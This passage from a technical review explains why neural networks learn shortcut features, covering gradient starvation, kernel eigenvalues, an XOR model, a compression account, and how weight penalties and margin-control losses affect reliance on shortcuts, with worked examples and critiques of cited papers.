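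The mechanism follows from the loss function. An example with margin m has a loss of log(1 + e^(−m)), and the slope of that loss has size 1/(1 + e^m). Every update to the weights multiplies an example's contribution by this slope. At a margin of 0 the slope is 0.5, at 3 it is about 0.05, and at 6 it is about 0.0025. The process then goes as follows:

1. At the start, all margins are near zero and every example contributes with a slope of about 0.5. The weights for both features grow, but those for the more available feature grow faster.
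2. The available feature soon produces large positive margins on the examples where it is right.
3. The slope on those examples falls towards zero. The same examples also contain the core feature, and they were the main source of updates that would have strengthened it.
4. Only the conflict group still has a large slope, because its margins are negative. If q is small, its share of the average is small too.

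The slope of the loss on an example depends on the total margin, regardless of which feature produced it. Once the shortcut has made an example's loss small, the example contributes almost nothing more to learning the core feature, even if it contains a lot of information about that feature.

Kernel theory explains the head start in more detail. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) divide a network's output into components, each of which the network learns at its own rate. In a very wide network trained with squared error, the remaining error in component i after time t is e^(−ηκᵢt) times its starting value, where η is the learning rate and κᵢ is the component's eigenvalue. If the shortcut's eigenvalue is ten times the core feature's, the core component still has 63% of its starting error when the shortcut component's error has fallen to 1%.

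Lim and colleagues prove that, in linear networks, components aligned with larger clusters of examples have larger eigenvalues. In a biased dataset, most examples fall into clusters where the shortcut matches the label, so the network learns the shortcut first. They also mapped the pixels that each component depended on in two-layer ReLU networks. In Waterbirds, the components with the largest eigenvalues depended on the background. In CelebA, they depended more on the edges of the face or the background than on the hair.

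In this theory, each component's error shrinks at a fixed rate regardless of the others, which explains the head start without any starvation. Lim and colleagues find that variation within each cluster is another reason the shortcut remains influential after training has converged. In an invented case, one cluster has 95% of the examples and another has 5%, and their centres are each at distance 1 from zero, in perpendicular directions. If the variance within the clusters is 1, their formula gives the large cluster's direction a weight of 0.49 and the small cluster's direction a weight of 0.05. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are much closer, at 0.99 and 0.83.

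This result and Hermann and colleagues' finding of almost no bias in linear models can both hold, although they seem to conflict. Hermann and colleagues' theorem assumes very little variation within a class, and Lim and colleagues' imbalance also disappears under that condition. The two groups also measure different things, because Hermann and colleagues subtract whatever part of a large cluster's influence the statistics justify. In Lim and colleagues' analysis, the preference remains when they limit the size of the margins, so training's tendency to maximise margins cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning.

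### A case simple enough to prove

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the whole process in one small network. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same. This rule, called exclusive or (XOR), is the core feature. Neither value alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction q of examples. The remaining values are random.

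The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Training uses gradient descent in batches, known as stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Every batch is new, so the network cannot memorise the conflict group, and there is no weight penalty. Whatever preference appears must come from the data, the network and gradient descent. Learning goes through these phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. A hidden unit has a weight on the shortcut and a weight on its own output. If the two have opposite signs, training flips the sign of the shortcut weight.
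- **Phase Ib** begins when the signs match. The two weights now reinforce each other, and the shortcut weight grows exponentially. The core weights are also growing by a similar percentage per step, but they start with a disadvantage of roughly √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answer depends on the shortcut for almost every input.
- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. Margins are now large and positive on ordinary examples, and about equally large and negative on the conflict group. The shortcut weight grows more slowly because most examples have a small slope. Growth of the core weights almost stops, because it shrinks exponentially as the margins rise.

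Phase II is a case of gradient starvation in which the rates are known exactly. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut, its accuracy on ordinary examples tends to 1 as d grows, while its accuracy on the conflict group tends to 0. Random guessing would get half the conflict group right, but the network gets nearly all of it wrong because it follows the shortcut even where the shortcut is misleading.

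The theorem requires q to shrink to zero faster than 1/log d as the number of input values d grows. Any real dataset has a fixed q and d, so the condition does not give a threshold for it. The proof needs this condition only in Phase II, to ensure that the shortcut weight keeps growing. The theorem also describes the network at a particular time, so it does not rule out the network learning XOR much later.

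When q is constant, the network may well prefer the shortcut. As the margins rise, ordinary examples contribute less to the gradient on the shortcut weight, while the conflict group contributes more in the opposite direction. The two contributions cancel when the shortcut alone produces a margin of log((1 − q)/q). At that point, the combined slope driving the core weights is 2q(1 − q), compared with 0.5 at the start.

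| q | Margin where the shortcut stops growing | Slope left for the core feature | Relative time for the core feature to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 0.095 | 1 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.020 | 3.2 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.002 | 22 |

The last column uses LaBonte and Muthukumar's formula for a single idealised hidden unit, with a starting core weight of 0.01. It indicates proportions, not actual training times. In a simulation with 100 input values and a q of 10%, the shortcut still strongly suppressed the core weights throughout the phases they plot.

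In other simulations with a larger q, several hidden units began to learn XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Some units specialised in XOR while others kept the shortcut, and the share of XOR units rose with q. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary because they have simulations and a one-unit analysis but no proof for a full network. If the pattern holds more widely, a network could classify the conflict group accurately and still have the shortcut.

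### The compression account

The accounts so far follow the weights step by step. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead ask which rule a network will end up with, given N training examples. They treat learning as a way to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The description has to include the model itself, and then whatever the model fails to predict. A label to which the model gave a probability of 50% costs one bit, while one at 99% costs about 0.015 bits. Leaving out a part that is the same for every model, the total is:

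total cost = model cost + N × excess data cost

A model that relies on a simple shortcut takes fewer bits to describe than one that relies on a more complex core feature, but it needs more bits to encode each label. The excess is the average number of bits per label beyond what the best possible predictions would need.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut model takes 200 bits to describe plus 0.30 excess bits per example, while a core model takes 2,000 bits plus 0.05 per example. The core model takes 1,800 more bits to describe but saves 0.25 bits on every example, so it has the smaller total after 1,800/0.25 = 7,200 examples.

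| Training examples | Total for shortcut model | Total for core model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 bits | 2,050 bits |
| 7,200 | 2,360 bits | 2,360 bits |
| 50,000 | 15,200 bits | 4,500 bits |

The figure of 0.30 is close to the number of excess bits a shortcut with a q of 5% needs when the core feature fully determines the label. If q falls to 1%, the excess drops to about 0.08 bits and the switch moves to about 60,000 examples. If q falls to 0.1%, the excess is about 0.01 bits, and the switch never happens because the shortcut model needs fewer bits at every dataset size.

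The network switches to the core feature when the conflict group has grown so large, even at the same q, that errors on it add a larger penalty than learning the core feature would. This requires a conflict group. In the COVID-19 data that DeGrave and colleagues built from two separate sources, q was zero, so no amount of similar data would have added a penalty for using the shortcut.

To test the account, Marty and colleagues trained small fully connected networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least five. The digit's shape always indicated the right answer, and its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks relied mainly on colour when trained on few examples and mainly on shape when trained on more. The change was gradual, with its midpoint near the predicted dataset size. Across many versions of this task and a related one, with different amounts of noise and complexity, the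 correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

The correlation is impressive, but the prediction depends on the networks more than it may appear to. Marty and colleagues estimated each model cost by training networks on one feature at a time and adding up how much worse their predictions were before they had fully learned it. A feature therefore counts as simple if networks need few examples to learn it. The correlation shows that how fast networks learn each feature separately predicts which one will dominate when the features are present together. It does not show that gradient descent literally searches for the shortest description, and nobody has tested the relation on large networks or ordinary photographs. All the networks were trained with a weak weight penalty and early stopping, and they still relied on colour when data were scarce.

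In the related task, by contrast, more data leads the network away from the core feature. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit's shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. They also divided the images into two equal groups. Red meant the label was "five or more" in one group, and green meant it in the other, so colour alone was useless. But a column of pixels at the edge of each image carried one of 50 patterns for its group, and a network that memorised all 100 patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones.

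Networks relied on the digit when they had a moderate amount of data, but with more data they switched to a rule based on the patterns and colour, which would fail on any new group of images. In the invented example, a third model that takes 12,000 bits to describe and has no excess bits per example would replace the core model at 10,000/0.05 = 200,000 examples. The core model would give the shortest total description only between 7,200 and 200,000 examples.

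A shortcut can therefore be more complex than the core feature. The hospital where an X-ray was taken may be an example in Zech and colleagues' data, since recognising it can involve subtle traces of image processing, but nobody has measured its complexity in this way. When the shortcut is more complex, simplicity bias protects against it, but a larger dataset removes that protection.

### Training time, batch size and architecture

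The compression formula includes the number of examples but not the length of training or the type of network, both of which can change the result. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared fully connected networks with transformers, the design behind current language models. The features were parities, where the label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even, and the network has to discover which bits count. Adding bits to a parity makes the feature less available without changing its predictivity.

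A transformer trained on a single 18-bit parity for a fixed 10,000 steps reached 75.7% test accuracy with 8,000 examples but only 50.1% with 80,000. With the larger dataset, the network had not fit even the training examples by the end of those steps. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, accuracy with 80,000 examples was 100%. An experiment that increases the data without increasing the training steps can therefore make a core feature seem unlearnable.

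Paren also trained a fully connected network and a transformer on data with two competing parities. With at least 80,000 examples, both used the better feature, as the compression account would suggest. In a harder test, the data had five easy features that were each right 60% of the time and one difficult feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but generally failed to use the difficult feature when it had ten or more bits. Unlimited fresh examples helped the fully connected network, but the transformer often did worse.

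Overall, transformers coped better with noisy features, while fully connected networks coped better with complex features. This is weak evidence about the effect of architecture, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and used a different learning rate, dropout and weight decay.

Batch size also affects how strongly a network prefers the shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, networks trained on coloured digits learned colour quickly and came to rely on the digit only later. Smaller batches, which make each update noisier, reduced the shortcut bias, while adding random noise to the images increased it. In the paper's theoretical analysis, gradient descent on the whole dataset favours the shortcut, while small-batch SGD favours the core feature.

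LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that SGD learns the shortcut first, which seems to contradict the game-theory analysis. However, their theorem requires large batches, where updates have little noise, and it covers a limited period of training. The game-theory analysis starts later and assumes that the network already has separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut. In the XOR simulations, these parts formed when q was large enough. When q is very small, the core part may never develop, in which case small-batch noise could not strengthen it.

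### What the accounts share, and what "simple" means

In all these accounts, a feature that is easier to learn gets an advantage that its predictivity does not justify. The conflict group also matters in both the gradient and compression accounts. In the XOR network, the slope left for the core feature is roughly proportional to q when q is small. In the compression formula, q determines the shortcut's penalty per example. If q is zero, little or nothing in either account moves a network from a simple, perfectly predictive shortcut to a harder core feature.

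Researchers do not agree on a definition of "simple". Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces in a decision boundary. Marty and colleagues count bits, which they estimate from how many examples a network needs. Paren lists further definitions, including low-frequency patterns, functions that a network with few weights can learn, features that a linear classifier can read from an untrained network, and functions that a short computer program can compute. Hermann and colleagues avoid the disagreement by using "availability" instead. Availability has no general formula either, so they have to choose what to vary, such as amplification or size in the image.

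Paren expects most of these measures to agree in practice, but they disagree on parity. A short program can compute a 22-bit parity, since it only has to list 11 positions and count the ones, yet fully connected networks needed about 80,000 examples to learn it reliably. How easily a person or a program can describe a feature is therefore a poor guide to which features a network learns first. Where a developer can isolate the candidate features, a better guide is how quickly a network learns each one when trained on it separately.

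## Why does a penalty on the weights not remove the shortcut?

A weight penalty depends only on the size of the weights, not on whether the network needs the features they apply to. A more available feature, such as one with larger values, can often have the same effect on the output with smaller weights, and so incur a smaller penalty. A linear model with two inputs illustrates this.

### A worked example

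The label y is +1 or −1, equally often. The first input is the core feature, which simply equals y. The second is the shortcut, 3z, where z is also +1 or −1 and usually matches y. The shortcut's values are three times as large as the core feature's. The model gives the core input a weight a and the shortcut input a weight b:

score = a·y + b·3z

The core feature therefore contributes a to the score and the shortcut contributes 3b. Training minimises the squared loss plus an ℓ2 penalty, a method known as ridge regression:

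L(a, b) = average of (score − y)² + λ(a² + b²)

Assume there are enough examples for the averages to match the underlying probabilities.

Suppose first that z always equals y, so q is zero. Every pair of weights with a + 3b = 1 fits the data perfectly, and the penalty has to choose between them. At the minimum, the slope of L is zero for both weights:

(a + 3b − 1) + λa = 0

3(a + 3b − 1) + λb = 0

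Comparing the two equations gives b = 3a for any positive λ. The shortcut then contributes 3b = 9a, nine times as much as the core feature. If z later points the wrong way, the margin is a − 9a = −8a, and the model gets the example wrong.

Now suppose that z equals y in only 90% of cases, so q is 10%. The average of y times z is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the equations become:

(1 + λ)a + 2.4b = 1

2.4a + (9 + λ)b = 2.4

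Their solution is a = (3.24 + λ)/D and b = 2.4λ/D, where D = λ² + 10λ + 3.24.

| λ | Core weight a | Shortcut weight b | Shortcut's contribution 3b | Margin, ordinary examples | Margin, conflict group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.80 | −0.21 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.42 | −0.29 |

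With no penalty, the core feature explains every label and the shortcut gets no weight. Any positive λ gives the shortcut some weight. The two features contribute equally when λ is 3.24/6.2, or about 0.52. Above that value, the model gets every conflict example wrong. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 90% on a same-distribution test set, and to 10% on a shifted test set where z is wrong nine times out of ten.

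Ordinary validation would help here, because a developer who tried several values of λ would find that small ones scored best. That changes when labels are noisy and examples are limited. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* analyses ridge regression under those conditions, with many core and shortcut inputs. It measures reliance on the shortcut as the covariance between the original label and the model's output after replacing the core part of the input with that of an unrelated example. In the worked example, that covariance is 2.4b.

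Without a penalty, the model's reliance on the shortcut averages zero if there are enough examples to determine the weights uniquely. With a penalty, the worked example's formula gives the average reliance, but with λ replaced by a larger number, τ. Limited data therefore acts like an additional penalty. At the value of λ that gives the lowest test loss on the training distribution, reliance on the shortcut is still rising with λ, so a developer who tunes λ by validation loss would tend to choose a penalty that makes the model use the shortcut.

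### The penalty charges for size, not irrelevance

To contribute 1 to the score, the core feature needs a weight of 1, which adds λ to the loss. The shortcut needs a weight of only 1/3, which adds λ/9. In general, a feature whose values are s times as large adds 1/s² as much to the loss for the same contribution.

Relying on the shortcut raises the squared loss only on the conflict group, so the smaller that group is, the weaker the penalty needed to make the shortcut dominate. In the worked example, the critical λ is 36q(1 − q)/(8 − 18q), where q is the conflict group's share. It falls from 0.52 when q is 10% to about 0.046 when q is 1%, and to about 0.0045 when q is 0.1%.

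A very strong penalty makes the weights so small that all scores are close to zero, and every example then has about the same influence on the weights. As λ grows, the weights approach 1/λ times the average of y times the input, which here is (1, 2.4). When the classes are equally common, this average is half the difference between the class means, which are (1, 2.4) for positive examples and (−1, −2.4) for negative ones. The weights therefore come to point along that difference, and the shortcut's contribution approaches 2.4 × 3 = 7.2 times the core feature's.

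With a weak penalty, the equations account for overlap between inputs, so the shortcut gets no weight once the core feature has explained the labels. A very strong penalty overwhelms that correction, and an input's weight then depends only on how much its own average differs between the classes. Every input whose average differs therefore gets a weight, whether the difference comes from the disease, the scanner or the position of the patient's shoulders.

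Cross-entropy loss has the same limit because its slope is about 0.5 on every example when the scores are near zero. The first step of gradient descent from zero weights also points in this direction, so stopping a linear model's training very early has much the same effect as penalising its weights heavily.

### ℓ1 penalties and standardised inputs

An ℓ1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which gives λ(|a| + |b|) in the worked example. It tends to set some weights to exactly zero, and this can remove the core feature instead of the shortcut. When z always equals y, a contribution of 1 adds λ to the penalty if it comes through the core feature but λ/3 if it comes through the shortcut, so the solution with the smallest penalty puts all the weight on the shortcut.

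Even when the training data include conflict examples, an ℓ1 penalty can leave the model using only the shortcut. If conflict examples make up 10% of the data (q = 10%), the core weight is about 1 − 1.02λ and the shortcut weight is about 0.22λ until the core weight reaches zero at a λ of about 0.98. The model then uses only the shortcut until λ reaches 4.8, where the shortcut weight also becomes zero.

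In this example, standardising the inputs (rescaling each to a standard deviation of 1) removes the shortcut's advantage by changing the shortcut input from 3z to z. With q still at 10%, an ℓ1 penalty then gives the shortcut no weight at any λ. An ℓ2 penalty still gives it some weight. When λ is 1, the weights are 0.40 for the core feature and 0.24 for the shortcut. The core feature always contributes more, so the model classifies every conflict example correctly. If z always equals y, standardising does not identify the core feature, because the ℓ2 penalty divides the weight equally between the two inputs and the ℓ1 penalty is the same however the weight is divided.

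A developer who trains a network to classify photographs can standardise the pixels, but the background spans many of them. Suppose nine standardised pixels each carry a copy of z. The model can contribute 1 to the score by giving each a weight of 1/9, for a total ℓ2 penalty of 9 × (1/81) × λ = λ/9. A single input of 3z has the same penalty, so a cue that fills more of the image incurs a smaller penalty even when every pixel has the same scale. The network also combines pixels into new features as it trains, and the developer cannot standardise those in advance.

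### Training that maximises margins

Leaving out the penalty, as the worked example might suggest, may not prevent shortcut learning, because gradient descent on cross-entropy loss tends to favour small weights even when λ is zero. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that this tendency can be enough to produce shortcut learning.

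Squared loss is lowest when an example's margin is exactly 1 and rises if the margin grows further, whereas cross-entropy loss keeps falling. If a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on cross-entropy therefore keeps enlarging the weights and never reaches a minimum. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of the weights still converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. So even without an ℓ2 penalty, training has the same preference for small squared weights that the penalty would add.

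Puli and colleagues tested the consequences on artificial data with 300 inputs. One input is the core feature y, one is the shortcut 10z, and the other 298 are random noise. The shortcut gives the correct label for 90% of the 1,000 training examples but only 10% of the 1,000 test examples. A linear model could classify every example in both sets correctly using the core feature alone.

The trained model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on the test set. Its accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% on the conflict group. The final training loss was around a billionth, so the optimiser had not got stuck at a poor solution. Simplicity bias, as Shah and colleagues define it, cannot explain the result either, because a single threshold on either feature separates the classes.

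Comparing the sums of squared weights explains why the maximum-margin solution can avoid the core feature. Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1, and the sum of squares is 1. The alternative has two parts:

1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives ordinary examples a margin of 1 and conflict examples a margin of −1. It adds only 0.01 to the sum of squares.
2. Small weights on the noise inputs raise the margins of the conflict examples by 2. Each example has its own random pattern of noise, and with many inputs these patterns hardly overlap. The model can therefore memorise the conflict examples with little effect on the rest. With d inputs and k conflict examples, this adds about 4k/d to the sum of squares.

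If there are 100 inputs for every conflict example, the total is about 0.05, a twentieth of the cost of using the core feature.

Puli and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose fewer than a tenth of the training examples are in the conflict group, there are enough inputs relative to the size of that group, and the shortcut's values are large enough. Then, with high probability, the maximum-margin classifier will rely more on the shortcut than on the core feature. Its accuracy on new conflict examples will be no better than guessing. This can happen even when the model is not overparameterised and has fewer weights than training examples.

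The theorem does not cover the paper's own experiment, because the proof needs more than 80 inputs for every conflict example and the experiment has about three. The experiment is therefore evidence that the effect can occur outside the conditions of the proof, but not that it always does. In another run, with 200 inputs, the model gave the shortcut some weight and still classified every test example correctly. As in the worked example, the shortcut causes errors only when it contributes more than the core feature.

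Puli and colleagues found that adding an explicit ℓ2 penalty did not solve the problem in an experiment with 800 inputs and 1,000 training examples. A λ of 10⁻⁸ raised test accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. It also lowered the test loss on the conflict group, so it seems to have reduced some of the memorising. Smaller penalties made little difference, and larger ones gave lower accuracy than no penalty. Their explanation matches the worked example. With values ten times as large, the shortcut can make the same contribution for a hundredth of the penalty, so a tighter limit on the weights pushes the model towards it.

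### Encouraging equal margins

In these data, a model that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin. Using the shortcut as well raises the margins of ordinary examples and lowers those of the conflict group. Puli and colleagues therefore propose *margin control*, a family of losses that favour equal margins. They prove that if there are fewer input dimensions than training examples, a linear model with the same positive margin on every training example uses only the core feature.

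This also explains why the worked example gave the right answer when λ was zero. Because y is +1 or −1, the squared loss (score − y)² equals (m − 1)², where m is the margin. This loss is lowest when every margin is 1, so it encourages equal margins even without a weight penalty.

Puli and colleagues test four margin-control losses, each of which falls as the margin grows to a certain point and then rises. One follows the cross-entropy curve up to a chosen margin and its mirror image beyond it. Another adds λ times the squared score to the cross-entropy, a method that Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced as spectral decoupling in their work on gradient starvation.

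Spectral decoupling also adds a penalty, but on the size of the score instead of the weights, so it does not favour inputs with larger values. In the worked example with q at 10%, replacing λ(a² + b²) with λ times the average squared score gives a = 1/(1 + λ) and b = 0, so the shortcut gets no weight at any penalty strength. If z always equals y, the penalty no longer prevents the model from using the shortcut, because a model that uses only the shortcut also gives every training example the same margin.

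Pezeshki and colleagues' theory of why spectral decoupling works assumes that training examples hardly overlap. In Puli and colleagues' data, two examples with the same label and shortcut value have an overlap of 101 before counting the noise. The theory therefore does not apply, but spectral decoupling still works. Puli and colleagues attribute its success to equal margins.

On the artificial data, linear models trained with margin control reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes through the training set, while those trained the standard way were still below 50% after 100,000. Results were similar for a network with one hidden layer of 200 units. Puli and colleagues then used pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group. The table gives worst-group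 accuracy. They chose settings using validation data with group labels for the first pair of columns, and with only class labels for the second.

| Dataset | Standard, group labels | Spectral decoupling, group labels | Standard, class labels | Spectral decoupling, class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% | 70.3% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 80.5% | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 69.9% | 60.7% | 67.8% |

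Spectral decoupling improved worst-group accuracy by 7 to 13 percentage points, although each figure averages only two runs. It still misclassified about 20% to 32% of the examples in the worst groups. Part of the error on CelebA comes from wrong labels. Even when Puli and colleagues trained on equal numbers from each group, worst-group accuracy was only 89%, and many of the misclassified photographs showed blond people labelled as not blond.

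All these networks, including those trained the standard way, also had weight decay. Tuning it along with the learning rate made a large difference to standard training on CelebA. Puli and colleagues attribute this to unstable training that kept margins from growing. Their theory assumes that the core feature determines the label exactly, which is reasonable for hair colour or bird species but less so for pneumonia, where radiologists may disagree about the same X-ray.

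### Five penalties tested on known and unknown features

Some penalties treat features differently depending on what people know about them. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analyse five penalties in a setting where experts have identified some of the core features, called known concepts. A pretrained network extracts other core features, called unknown concepts, from the input along with shortcuts, and nobody can tell the unknown concepts from the shortcuts. A linear model then predicts the label from the known concepts and all the extracted features.

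The first two methods are ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties that apply only to features other than the known concepts. The third, expert yielded estimates (EYE), combines ℓ1 and ℓ2 terms to encourage the model to use the known concepts. The last two are weighted ℓ2 penalties. Causal regularisation puts a larger penalty on features that are less likely to cause the label, and causal effect regularisation penalises features more when their estimated effect on the label is smaller. Hong and colleagues treat these two as equivalent and test only the second.

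Their artificial label depends on two known concepts, C₁ and C₂, and two unknown ones, U₁ and U₂:

Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂

They built three versions of the shortcut S and replaced S with random values in the test data. All inputs were standardised, and λ was 0.001.

| Shortcut in the training data | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.5C₁ − 0.5C₂ (known concepts only) | All tested penalties removed reliance on the shortcut |
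| −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂ (includes unknown concepts) | Only causal effect regularisation worked |
| Y plus random noise | Only causal effect regularisation worked |

The first result holds because the known concepts contain all the information in S, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties do not apply to the weights on those concepts. Giving S any weight therefore increases the penalty without improving the fit.

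In the second case, the label is exactly 4C₁ + S, so one shortcut can replace both unknown concepts. With standardised inputs, the ℓ1 penalty is 3 for using U₁ and U₂ but only 2.29 for using S, and the ℓ1 model put all the weight on S, as expected. The ℓ2 penalty is 5 for using U₁ and U₂ and 5.25 for using S, but only 2.6 for relying about equally on the two concepts and the shortcut. The ℓ2 model did spread its weight over all three. Standardising did not prevent either failure because the shortcut's advantage came from summarising several features in one.

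When Hong and colleagues tested causal effect regularisation, they set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 by hand and every other feature's effect to 1, so the penalty on the shortcut was far stronger than on any other feature. The method's success therefore shows that a penalty can remove a shortcut somebody has already identified, but not that the method can find one.

Hong and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a neural network, applying the penalties to the weights in its first layer. The penalties then failed even when the shortcut depended only on known concepts. They suggest that the network's depth weakened the penalties. Training could, for example, shrink the first-layer weights on the shortcut and enlarge later weights to compensate. Since the later weights aren't penalised, the network could keep using the shortcut while incurring almost no penalty.

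Results on more realistic data were mixed. With coloured handwritten digits, a suitable penalty greatly improved performance on a test set where the colours were reversed. But the known concepts came from a network trained on digits with random colours, which a developer would not normally have. On a version of MultiNLI, penalties above 0.01 reduced the shortcut's weights but also made predictions worse. In a third test, which involved predicting how long patients would stay in intensive care, Hong and colleagues added ten artificial shortcuts derived from the answer. The penalties had limited success in removing the model's reliance on these shortcuts.

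They also derive conditions under which each penalty removes a shortcut of the form S = δ_cC + δ_uU, and claim that standardising all the variables guarantees that the ℓ1 penalty will remove it, because δ_c + δ_u is then 1. This is generally wrong, because if C and U are uncorrelated, standardising makes the sum of the *squares* equal to 1. Suppose the label and the shortcut are both (C + U)/√2. If the ℓ1 penalty applies to the weights on all three features, it is 1.41 for a model that uses C and U but only 1 for a model that uses S, so minimising it again favours the shortcut.

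### Can an ℓ2 penalty increase the shortcut's weight?

Hong and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that an ℓ2 penalty never makes a shortcut's weight larger than it would be without one. The worked example contradicts this. If y is an unknown concept, 3z is the shortcut and there are no known concepts, the shortcut's weight is 0 without a penalty and 0.17 when λ is 1. The proposition still fails when the inputs are standardised, because the shortcut's weight then rises from 0 to 0.24.

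The error is in the last steps of the proof. Hong and colleagues rotate the coordinates so that the penalty acts on each one separately. They correctly show that each rotated coordinate moves towards zero as λ grows under an ordinary ℓ2 penalty. But they then treat these coordinates as the original weights. Each original weight is a mixture of rotated coordinates, so it can grow when those coordinates shrink by different amounts.

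In the worked example, the rotated coordinates are 0.267 and 0.964 when λ is 0, and both are about 0.242 when λ is 1. The penalty shrinks the second much more than the first. The shortcut's weight is 0.964 times the first coordinate minus 0.267 times the second. Without a penalty, these two terms are equal, so the weight is zero. With the penalty, they are 0.233 and 0.065, which leaves a weight of about 0.17.

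The proof has another problem with the two causal penalties. They penalise some features more than others, so the rotation that simplifies the data does not generally let the penalty act on each coordinate separately.

Hong and colleagues' own experiments also conflict with the proposition. They report that ℓ1, ℓ2 and EYE penalties increased the model's dependence on the shortcut when it included unknown concepts. In another experiment, they varied the correlation between the shortcut and the unknown concept. At a training correlation of 0.33, the average squared test error was 0.33 without a penalty, 1.32 with ℓ2 and 4.30 with EYE. Training error was close to zero in all three cases, and only the shortcut's link to the other features differed between the training and test data, so the extra error suggests that the penalties increased reliance on the shortcut.

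A weaker version of the proposition is true. Increasing λ in an ordinary ℓ2 penalty never increases the sum of the squared weights it penalises. In the worked example, that sum falls from 1 to 0.12 as λ goes from 0 to 1, while the shortcut's weight rises.

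## What happens when real networks are regularised more strongly or made larger?

The calculations so far apply to linear models, and a deep network might behave differently. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues tested stronger regularisation on ResNet50, a 50-layer image network pretrained on other images. With the default λ of 0.0001, they trained it for 300 passes through Waterbirds and 50 through CelebA. They then raised λ to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. In a separate test of early stopping, they kept the default λ and trained for a single pass.

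| Dataset | Regularisation | Average accuracy, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds | Strong ℓ2 penalty | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| CelebA | Default | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong ℓ2 penalty | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% |

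On Waterbirds, the strong penalty reduced the worst group's generalisation gap from 40 percentage points to about 14, because the network now did badly on that group's training images too. It correctly classified only 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and only 4 after early stopping.

Those 56 images are 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, and the 1,387 blond men are 0.9% of CelebA's. Standard training minimises the average loss, so errors on such small groups add little to it. To classify these images correctly, a network must either learn the core feature well enough to outweigh the shortcut or memorise the images individually, and both can require larger weights. If the penalty on weights is strong, the larger weights can increase the objective by more than classifying these images correctly reduces it.

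Early stopping hurts the same groups, but it does so by ending training after the network has learned the shortcut and before it has learned to handle the exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR network misclassified almost the whole conflict group at a similar stage.

On CelebA, the strong penalty raised average accuracy by one point. A developer choosing λ by average validation accuracy would probably have picked the strong penalty, even though the network did no better on blond men.

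In the penalty results, the drop on CelebA, from 41.1% to 37.8%, could be chance, since the standard error in a related experiment was 3.7 points. The drop on Waterbirds is far too large to be chance. However, Sagawa and colleagues also had to lower the learning rate to keep training stable, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA. A low learning rate can itself increase reliance on a shortcut, so the penalty may account for only part of the drop. The early-stopping results do not have this problem.

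Sagawa and colleagues also searched over three values of λ and all stopping points, keeping the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Standard training then reached 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, not much better than with the default settings. Puli and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and got better results on both datasets, especially CelebA. However, both searches needed validation examples with group labels.

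In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) tested seven penalty strengths (λ) on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They added a coloured border to each image, and its colour matched the class in 95% of the training images. On test images without borders, accuracy was 58–69% for λ of 0.01 or less, 55–58% for λ between 0.05 and 0.3, and 26–44% for λ of 0.5 or more. The strongest penalties may have stopped the network from learning much, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence that they increased reliance on the border. The results also don't support the preprint's theory, which predicts that moderate weight decay will eventually move a network from the shortcut to the real features.

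### Training for the worst group

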